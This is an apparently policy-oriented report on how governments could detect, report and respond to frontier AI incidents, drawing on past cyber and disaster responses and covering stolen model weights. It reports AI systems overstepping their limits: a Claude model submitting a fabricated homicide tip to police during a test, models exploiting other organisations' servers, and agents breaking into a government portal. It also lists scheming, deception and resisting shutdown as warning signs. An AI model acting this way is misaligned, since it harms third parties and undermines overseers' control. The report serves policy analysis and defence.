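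In cyberattacks, the information is more often outside government. Russian hackers entered the network of SolarWinds, a Texas software company, as early as January 2019, according to GAO findings reported in Potomac Officers Club's *GAO Reports on Federal Agencies' Response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange Breaches*. They hid malicious code in updates SolarWinds sent its customers and used it to get into nine federal agencies. The government learned of this in December 2020, after the security company FireEye found the code while investigating a breach of its own network.

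The response then began quickly. CISA issued emergency instructions to federal agencies on 13 December, and the White House activated a Cyber Unified Coordination Group three days later, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The 2016 cyber directive had left little doubt about who should lead. But the hackers had already been at work for almost two years. Agencies told GAO that sharing information was often slow even after the group formed, and that some of them had not kept the records investigators needed.

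Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down its pipeline on 7 May 2021 after criminals locked its business computers and demanded a ransom. Many petrol stations had run dry by the time it restarted the pipeline five days later. The company had called the FBI but not CISA, which heard about the attack from the FBI. Four days after the attack, CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators that he did not think the company would have called his agency at all. He was still waiting for technical details that could help protect other companies.

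This case involved some confusion over roles as well. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversaw pipeline security, the Energy Department led the federal response, and the FBI ran the investigation. TSA had relied on voluntary guidelines, and its pipeline branch was down to one full-time employee in 2014. Within three weeks of the attack, TSA ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. That rule addressed the missing information, and TSA could have issued it before the attack.

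Even Microsoft lacked important facts about the 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online, its hosted email service. Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that let them forge access to customers' accounts. They got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations (IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says*, 2024) and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed suspicious activity on 15 June (ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*), partly because it paid Microsoft for detailed activity logs that many other customers did not have.

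### The loss of the Cyber Safety Review Board

Most of what the public knows about the Exchange Online case comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents. Its members came from government and industry. The board could not compel testimony, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

*US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the board's summary, which concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board also found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. The company had published a likely explanation in September 2023 and did not correct it until March 2024, while the board was finishing its work. A government relying on Microsoft's public account would have been wrong for six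 months about how the break-in happened.

In January 2025, on the first day of Trump's second term, the acting head of Homeland Security ended the membership of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. He said he wanted to stop the misuse of resources (Cybersecurity Dive). The board had recently begun to investigate how a Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into nine American telecommunications companies. A dismissed member said the board had taken a few years to work out how to run an investigation, and a former member expected any successors to start from scratch (Axios, *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025).

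Members of Congress now want a replacement that also covers AI. Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 would create a five-member board that could subpoena witnesses (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board would study near misses as well as successful attacks, and it would not assign legal blame, which might make companies more willing to talk. The bill covers attacks by AI agents on federal systems and critical infrastructure, so the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a second, bipartisan proposal in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. Neither board would run a response, so they would help with future incidents only by explaining past ones.

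### Two responses that worked

In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange Server, the version of its email software that organisations run on their own machines. The White House formed a group to coordinate the response and, for the first time, invited private companies to join such a group (The Washington Times (2021)). Microsoft made a one-click tool for organisations without security staff, and CISA tracked how many servers remained exposed. On 19 April the White House announced it was winding down the group's surge effort because many more servers had the fix and the number of victims had fallen (White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021)).

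The White House was praising its own work, but ExecutiveGov reports that GAO also found that having one central forum helped agencies and companies cooperate. The group had the advantage that officials had responded to the SolarWinds hack three months earlier and everyone agreed what the problem was. Microsoft, which understood the software, also took part and had a fix to distribute. But the fix did not remove hackers who were already inside, and the FBI had to get a court's permission to delete their back doors from hundreds of servers.

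During Hurricane Katrina, the Coast Guard's local commanders already had the authority to launch rescues, so they did not have to wait for Washington to decide who was in charge. Its crews rescued more than 30,000 people, and GAO's investigators praised it for preparing before the storm arrived. This suggests that some tasks need less coordination if officials assign authority in advance. Advance authority works best when the task is as clear as lifting people off roofs. A duty officer deciding whether to cut off an AI model that hospitals use would face a harder choice.

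### What would carry over to an AI incident

Confusion over who leads would probably recur in any kind of emergency, because it arises where one plan ends and another begins. In the grid example, an AI incident crosses at least as many of these boundaries as the flights from China did. Naming a lead early is the quickest remedy, but Crimson Contagion shows that this achieves little by itself. If the president put CISA in charge of AI incidents tomorrow, it would be in roughly the same position as HHS in 2019, named as the lead but without the power to direct other departments or the money to pay them. CISA is also still rebuilding after losing about 1,000 workers, and House Democrats have proposed a law requiring a full assessment of its workforce needs (Starks (2026), in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*).

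An AI incident would create a different kind of staff shortage, though. Katrina and COVID-19 required thousands of people to move supplies, run shelters and answer requests from states. Finding and stopping an AI agent may need only a few dozen specialists who understand the model, and many of them work for its developer. FEMA was able to help HHS in March 2020 because it had a large general workforce, but no federal agency has a comparable reserve of AI engineers. If the incident caused a long blackout or an epidemic, the government would need both the specialists and a large general workforce.

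Other problems depend on the type of incident. The habit of waiting for governors to ask for help did great harm in 2005. It would matter much less after a theft of model weights, which damages nothing in any particular state, than after an AI-assisted attack that cut off power or water.

Missing information is likely to be a worse problem with AI than it was in Katrina. Bahamonde worked for the government, so a better reporting line could have got his news to the White House sooner. SolarWinds and Exchange Online are closer comparisons, because the evidence was on company systems and the companies had missed it. A similar delay occurred after OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency, in June 2026. Johnson reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and, according to Australia's prime minister, told the government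 on 10 September by emailing a general inbox. For about three months, no Australian agency knew about the breach, so it made no difference which one was supposed to lead.

The speed of an incident also matters. American officials changed the leadership of the COVID-19 response three times and still had months to recover. An incident as fast as the Hugging Face break-in would not allow that. The success with Exchange Server depended on a fix that Microsoft could send to every customer and on a count of unprotected machines, used to tell when the work was nearly done. A developer could do something similar for a fault in a model on its own servers, but not for stolen copies.

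## How would a government find out, and when should it declare an emergency?

A government would probably learn of a frontier AI incident from the company whose model was involved, or from a victim. California and the European Union already require developers to report some incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws limit how long a company can wait to report an incident after discovering it, but they do much less to make companies look for incidents. They also don't specify when officials should treat a report as an emergency.

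### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It applies from 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). Developers must report any "critical safety incident", but a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

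The term also covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Deception is the only category that does not require actual harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

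Under these definitions, a developer would not have to tell California that a foreign government had copied its best model if nobody had been hurt. The Hugging Face break-in probably would not have qualified as a reportable incident either.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines critical safety incidents in the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York gives developers less time to report than California does, and its 72-hour period starts earlier, once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A company in New York therefore has less room to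 delay its report while its lawyers work out what happened.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The deadlines are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary compliance guide written for the European Commission. The code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, even if nobody has been injured. The act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that do not follow the code must show that they comply with the act in some other way.

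| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
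| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, though the code itself is voluntary |

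Under the two American laws, developers report to state offices, which don't have to pass the reports on. California's office may forward a report to the federal government, and New York's may share one with other public bodies. In an urgent case, a developer could meet its legal duty by calling a local police force. CISA or the FBI might then learn of a national threat days later, or through the press.

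No federal law fills this gap. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, says California, New York and the EU are the three jurisdictions that require AI incident reports, but warns that "reporting is not response". The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

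Some less prominent provisions could be more useful in a crisis than the deadlines. New York will require each large developer to name three contacts who can answer the state's questions. Large developers must also regularly send both states summaries of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of frontier models. In California, the public can report incidents through the same online portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Public reporting matters because the victim of an AI agent may notice the agent before its developer does, as Hugging Face did.

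### The arithmetic of delay

The time that passes before a government can respond to an incident has three parts:

total delay = time to detect + time to report + time to assess

A reporting deadline limits only the middle part. A case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows how little that can achieve.

On the night of 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carried them out. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for tips about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the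 page did not describe a suspect.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Detection had taken 72 days, and the company took another nine to tell the police, on 7 October. The police found the tip in the website's records and confirmed that the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That check took three days at most. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

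The next table shows how long the police would have waited to hear about the tip under different rules.

| Rule | Days to detect | Days to report | Days until the police knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 72 | 9 | 81 |
| A 15-day deadline, with the company using all of it | 72 | 15 | 87 |
| A 72-hour deadline | 72 | 3 | 75 |
| A 24-hour deadline | 72 | 1 | 73 |
| A weekly check of the logs that catches the tip, with no change in reporting | 7 at most | 9 | 16 at most |

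Even a 24-hour deadline would have saved only eight of the 81 days, while a weekly check could have saved at least 65. None of the three laws seems to have required Anthropic to report the tip, since it injured nobody and caused no serious damage.

The tip did little harm, but it was one of several incidents in the report Anthropic published on 9 October. Claude models had also exploited software flaws on other organisations' servers and found ways to reach data that the owners charged for. On another government website, a model submitted forms when it should have stopped before the last step. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving American public bodies and notified each agency. It also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

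A reporting deadline helps more when the company already knows about the incident. OpenAI took between ten days and six weeks to tell the government after it learned that its agents had broken into Services Australia. A 72-hour limit could have removed most of that delay.

Laws that count the reporting deadline from discovery also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that seldom checks its logs will have fewer to report. Companies have other reasons to look, including their reputation and the risk of lawsuits, but governments that want earlier warnings will probably have to require monitoring as well as reporting. The EU code partly does this by asking companies to track and document relevant information before anything goes wrong. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants this because early signs of an incident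 are often scattered across different records and may be overwritten before the company realises what happened.

Even with better monitoring, developers would miss some evidence of misuse. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that the most important gap in governing AI-assisted cyberattacks is the lack of evidence of actual misuse, because each organisation sees only part of an attack. For example, a developer may see someone asking for code, while a hospital sees an intruder on its network. Four large American developers have agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It was unclear how the agreement would work in practice, and because it is only among developers, it does not provide for sharing the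 hospital's evidence.

Assessment was quick in Philadelphia because the police had the record and could see what had happened to it. It would take much longer if officials had to find out whether an AI agent was still running or whether a thief had copied a file, and they might have to rely on the developer for both answers.

### A proposal to report weakened safety claims

The state laws mostly require a report only after someone has been hurt. Other dangerous industries report problems earlier. In 2024, for example, an American nuclear plant notified its regulator because a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a similar system for frontier AI.

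Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. The developer would support general claims, such as the claim that the model does not create an unacceptable cyber risk, with narrower claims and test results. One narrower claim might be that the model cannot meaningfully help a technically trained person who is not a cybersecurity expert attack critical infrastructure.

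After release, any event that weakened one of these claims would count as an incident. If the developer found that its model was coaching someone through an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to tell a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency could coordinate containment if necessary, then investigate the cause with access to the model and the company's documents. It could then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

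Ortega compares this with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" death, disrupted infrastructure or other serious harm. An engineer on night duty may not know whether an attack on a water company's website could plausibly lead to a disaster. Checking the event against a list of written claims should be easier, and it could spare the agency some irrelevant reports. The 24-hour limit resembles existing rules for laboratories that let a genetically engineered organism escape. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report, depending on the event's severity.

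A weakness is that companies would have a reason to make as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and require certain broad claims. But broad claims bring back some of the uncertainty the system was meant to remove, because people will disagree about whether a single misuse weakens the claim that a model is safe overall. Ortega leaves the standard of evidence for later research.

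The proposal also covers only publicly released models, although Ortega says it could extend to internal use. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so a system for 2027 would need that extension. The 24 hours start at discovery, so the proposal would not have revealed the Philadelphia tip any sooner.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries to identify the choices involved in designing a reporting system, including whether to count near misses, whether people can report anonymously, and what happens after a report arrives. California and New York have settled most of these questions but specify little about what follows a report. Their offices must review reports and publish anonymised annual summaries, which will help with policy but not with an incident in progress.

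### Warning levels for loss of control

Once a report arrives, officials need some way to judge how serious it is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven signs to watch for:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend
- manipulation of people
- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
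- acquiring resources or access without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal competently in a new situation
- gradual changes in behaviour after release

The institute then sets out levels of warning from 0 to 5.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs of loss of control |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
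| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring at scale with few options for containing it |

The scale is better at tracking a trend than at classifying a single event. The Hugging Face incident began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it also measurably harmed another company, which suggests level 4. Two officials reading the same report could reasonably rate it three levels apart.

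The institute planned to publish specific measures later, so it has not yet specified who should do what at each level. The US cyber severity scale, by contrast, already determines which incidents count as significant. China also sorts cyber incidents into tiers. If governments adopted the institute's levels, they would have to attach actions to them. The serious actions would have to start well before level 5, because an emergency declared at that point would come after most of the useful options had gone.

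### Three rehearsals in Europe

Table-top exercises offer some evidence of how senior officials would decide whether to declare an emergency without an agreed threshold. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, held, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

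In the first of the scenario's two turns, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government's leverage over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much, because criminals could switch to the competitor's model.

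In all three countries, the players spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis. Criminals attack companies every day, and in the scenario these attacks became faster and more numerous, with no obvious point at which they became an emergency. Shamir and colleagues conclude that governments should agree on escalation thresholds beforehand, so that officials can spend that time responding.

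The government's stake in FlowGPT made the decision harder. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company that ministers regarded as a strategic asset. The players also had no independent way to test how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. They wanted governments to have their own technical staff and to use public funding and contracts to get more information from developers.

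Nobody had prepared a baseline assessment of which government systems and critical services were most exposed, so the players could not decide what to protect first. Their ideas ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on important systems. They found specific advice for the organisations most at risk more useful than either a broad public warning or silence. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis. The players also discussed how to use the political attention to get funding for lasting improvements.

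Three sessions with one scenario cannot show how much time a threshold would save, and the organisers chose a scenario in which the start of the crisis was unclear. Still, officials in three systems of government got stuck on the same question, so the problem is unlikely to lie in one country's habits.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement

If a government fixes its threshold in advance, officials don't have to argue about what counts as an emergency in the first hours of a crisis. A fixed threshold also protects officials who would otherwise have to accuse a company that their own minister had championed. During Hurricane Katrina, a clear trigger might have led the federal government to activate its disaster plan sooner.

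Anyone who writes a threshold has to guess what the next incident will look like. California's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries is clear, but it would be a bad trigger for an emergency response, which should start early enough to prevent that harm. Thresholds based on warning signs are met sooner but are easier to dispute. They also go out of date quickly, since behaviour that alarms experts one year may be common the next.

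Officials who rely on judgement can respond to events that no one foresaw. On 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration closed American airspace for the first time, about an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the reactor accident began. Ortega cites both as examples of containment. The aviation officials could at least see that planes were hitting buildings, while the damage at Three Mile Island was hidden inside a reactor. An incident inside a developer's servers would also be hard to see.

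Whether to act now or wait depends on the harm a false alarm would do (F), the extra harm from responding late to a real emergency (L), and the chance that the emergency is real (p). Acting now is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means p must exceed F ÷ (F + L). If a late response would add 19 times as much harm as a false alarm would do, officials should act when they think there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real.

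Nobody can precisely measure the harm from a false alarm or a delay in an AI incident, but it clearly differs from one step to the next. A false alarm that brings six people onto a call at night disrupts their sleep, while one that cuts off a model used by hospitals could injure patients and might make companies hesitate to report the next incident. OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026, but a government order affecting millions of customers would be far more disruptive. Delay usually does more harm when the danger can spread by copying, as with stolen weights or an agent moving between servers.

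Governments should therefore set fixed, low thresholds for steps that are easy to take and reverse, such as calling the developer, preserving logs and convening the agencies. A credible report that an agent was running outside its developer's control could trigger all of these, even if nobody had been hurt. More disruptive steps require officials to use judgement, but they can agree in advance who will decide and how long they have.

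Too many alarms cause problems even if each one takes little effort to handle, because staff who join a call every week about a harmless fault will eventually stop taking the calls seriously. The agency receiving the reports would need people who can dismiss most of them quickly. It would also need a clear rule for standing down, so that officials who raise the alarm too early can end it without embarrassment.

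## What could a government do after model weights are stolen?

A government has little chance of getting stolen model weights back, because the thief can copy the file as soon as it arrives. The government can still work out what the thief took, try to keep copies from spreading, and help likely victims prepare. How much these steps achieve depends mostly on how soon the developer notices the theft and how far the stolen model is ahead of models that anyone can download.

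### Why it is worse than a data breach

Stolen model weights work without the developer's servers, so the developer cannot cancel them the way a company cancels stolen passwords or card numbers. Even the Microsoft key used in the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion stopped working once Microsoft blocked it. According to RAND researchers quoted by Wasil and colleagues, a thief could in some cases use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

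The thief also escapes most of the safeguards. Filters and customer monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover a stolen copy. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) makes this point about models that developers publish, and it applies equally to stolen ones.

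### What the thief still needs

Cloud companies may be able to spot a thief who has no data centre, because using a stolen frontier model at scale takes a lot of hardware. The largest open-weight models of 2026 have about 2.8 trillion weights. If a closed model of that size stores each weight in one byte, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, and just holding them in memory requires at least 20 Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each. A foreign intelligence service could easily get 20 chips, and a criminal group could probably rent them. Running thousands of agents at once, or training a stronger successor, would take far more chips.

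The thief also needs software to run the model and tools that let an agent browse the web or execute commands. The developer may have written the software for its own hardware, but skilled engineers could probably rebuild both it and the tools. These obstacles would slow a criminal group much more than a state with its own AI industry.

### Confirming the theft and preserving evidence

A government would first need to find out whether a complete, readable copy of the weights left the developer's network. Developers often split a large model's weights across many files, and a thief who has only half of them cannot run the model. Encrypted files are useless without the key. Sending 2.8 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than six hours, so the transfer may show up in traffic records, although a thief could spread it over weeks to make it less noticeable.

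The developer and its cloud provider hold those records. CISA can help interpret them, and the intelligence agencies may have intercepted the thieves' communications. Wasil and colleagues point out that a theft is easier to detect after it has happened, but that detecting it then is less useful.

An intrusion in October 2026 showed how much outsiders depend on the developer at this stage. Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. It was working under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's security (Chowdhary 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through other suppliers' business software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic said they never reached model weights, source code or customers'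 conversations. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

Anthropic told federal officials about the intrusion and said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Washington Post* reporting. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well the company guards its weights, but it suggests that a spy could learn a lot from the less protected systems, including which employees work on the best models and what they earn.

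The developer should first cut the outgoing connection. Investigators would normally like to watch an intruder for a while before blocking them, but a few hours might be enough for the thief to finish copying the weights. The developer should then keep the affected machines running and copy their logs before anything overwrites them. Meanwhile, the FBI can ask cloud and network companies to preserve their own records.

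### Identifying the thief

A government can try to identify the thief through a criminal investigation, a counter-intelligence investigation, or both. In the United States, the FBI runs both kinds. Prosecutors need evidence that will convince a jury, but counter-intelligence officers want to know who sent the thief and may prefer to leave a suspect free until they find out. American law punishes the theft of trade secrets more severely when the thief intends to benefit a foreign government.

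A case at OpenAI shows how long it can take to establish a foreign connection, even with a suspect in custody. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the company found a recording device plugged into the back of a conference room television. OpenAI told the FBI and put a camera in the room, which filmed one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

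Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reported that prosecutors say Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations, many of them about possible trade secrets. He has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026)). Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January.

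In October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the alleged spying case against a Saudi former OpenAI engineer underscored why winning the AI race was a matter of national security. Six weeks later, the judge granted the engineer bail and said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors had pointed to his ties to Saudi officials and the Saudi consulate's offer to pay his bail, whatever the amount, and they may still find more evidence. But if this had been a theft of weights, any response that depended on naming a foreign government would still have been on hold in late November, and a thief working from abroad would be even harder to identify.

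### Stopping the copy from spreading

The best chance of containing a stolen copy of the weights is in the first hours, while it may still be on a single rented server. If the server is in the United States, the FBI can get a warrant to seize it. If it is abroad, the government needs either help from the local police or military hackers who can break in and delete the file. Even then, nobody could be sure that the thief had not made another copy.

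The tools available afterwards are slower. The Treasury can impose sanctions on the thief and on companies that knowingly use the model, which freezes their American assets and makes banks and cloud providers reluctant to deal with them. But the government must first identify them, and sanctions do little to someone who uses the model in secret. Export controls have a similar limit. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, but Anthropic could do so only because it ran the servers, which it would not do for a stolen copy.

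Diplomacy is more likely to work with a state than with criminals. Wasil and colleagues warn that once weights have spread, the government may have to coordinate with everyone who holds them. A state that stole a model to get ahead of its rivals has reason not to pass it on, so the two governments might at least agree to keep it from third parties. Criminals are more likely to sell it. If someone posts the weights publicly, containment is no longer possible, and officials should focus on defence.

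### Judging what the thief can now do

The developer has the best information about the model's abilities, and CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute may have tested it too. Officials need test results for a version without safeguards, because the thief can remove them. If the model is still in development, the developer may be the only one with results.

Governments also need to read a model's test results carefully. US intelligence agencies tested Anthropic's Mythos on sensitive government computer systems in 2026. An official said the model identified vulnerabilities within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, said it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. If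 a thief took such a model, defenders would have some time to make repairs under the first account, but might be justified in disconnecting systems that night under the second.

### How long stolen weights stay valuable

A stolen model gives the thief an advantage until anyone can download one that is equally good. The time this takes can be estimated from the gap between closed and open-weight models:

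- for a released model, months of advantage = gap − months since release
- for an unreleased model, months of advantage = gap + months until release

In mid-2026 the best open-weight model was 3.4 months behind the closed model it matched, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On cybersecurity alone, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months.

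| When the theft happens | Advantage in general use | Advantage in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Two months after release | 1.4 months | 2 to 5 months |
| On the day of release | 3.4 months | 4 to 7 months |
| Four months before release | 7.4 months | 8 to 11 months |

Slow detection would use up much of this time. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. If a developer took that long to notice the theft of a newly released model, only about a month of the general advantage would remain when the response began.

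The estimate assumes a constant gap, but on the Artificial Analysis scores the gap has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months, and the British institute measured a cybersecurity gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. If private tests better reflect what a thief wants to do, the advantage could last about twice as long as estimated from public tests.

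The figures for an unreleased model are probably too low, because some developers catch up with a closed model by training on its answers, which they cannot do until they have access to it. If the developer never releases the model, there is no release date to count from.

The calculation also assumes that the thief only runs the model. A state with its own AI laboratories could study the weights or use the model to speed up its research, and it would keep those gains even after open-weight models had caught up with the stolen one.

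The danger continues after the thief's advantage ends, because by then many more people have the same abilities, and they may not even have to remove any safeguards. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Governments can therefore treat the estimate as a deadline for repairs. If a stolen model can break into a water company's network today, a free one probably will be able to within the year, so repairs prompted by the theft are worthwhile even if the police recover every copy.

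### Secrecy or early warning

Investigators have good reasons to keep a theft quiet. A thief who does not know about the investigation may keep using the same servers and contacts, and an announcement could reveal how an intelligence agency discovered the theft. OpenAI stayed silent for the nine days between finding the device and the arrest, which allowed the FBI to get its video. The wait probably did little harm, because executives who know that a room is bugged can meet elsewhere. Silence about stolen weights could do more harm, because a hospital, for example, cannot protect itself from a stolen model it has not heard about.

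Officials can often warn people without revealing the theft. CISA regularly tells organisations to fix particular flaws urgently, and it doesn't have to explain why those flaws have become more pressing. However, a fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October report which found that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates.

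Early warnings would be most useful to a small number of organisations. Other AI developers need to know how the thief got in, since they may use the same software. Cloud companies can look for unfamiliar customers running a very large model. The operators of the systems that did worst in the model's tests should be warned next. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so officials should set a date, days rather than months away, when they will widen the warning unless investigators can show they are close to an arrest or a seizure. The law may require wider disclosure sooner anyway, because a developer that follows the EU's code has five days to report the theft to the European Commission.

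### Strengthening defences

The developer has to close the route the thief used, and the government has to consider whether other developers could stop the same attack. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to judge this by describing five levels of security, each matched to a stronger attacker. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states when the theft is a top priority for them.

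Wasil and colleagues draw on the fifth level to describe what a government might require for the most dangerous models, including isolated networks, hardware with its communication functions disabled, security clearances for key staff and strict limits on who can access the weights. They also suggest that the government could order a security lockdown of a data centre if it learned of a planned theft.

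A company cannot keep a model on an isolated network and also sell access to it over the internet. The strictest security measures are therefore most practical before release, when few people need to use the model and its weights would be worth the most to a thief. Even then, they would slow down the company's own researchers, and a company racing its competitors is unlikely to accept that unless the others have to do the same.

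## What could be done about AI agents that nobody controls?

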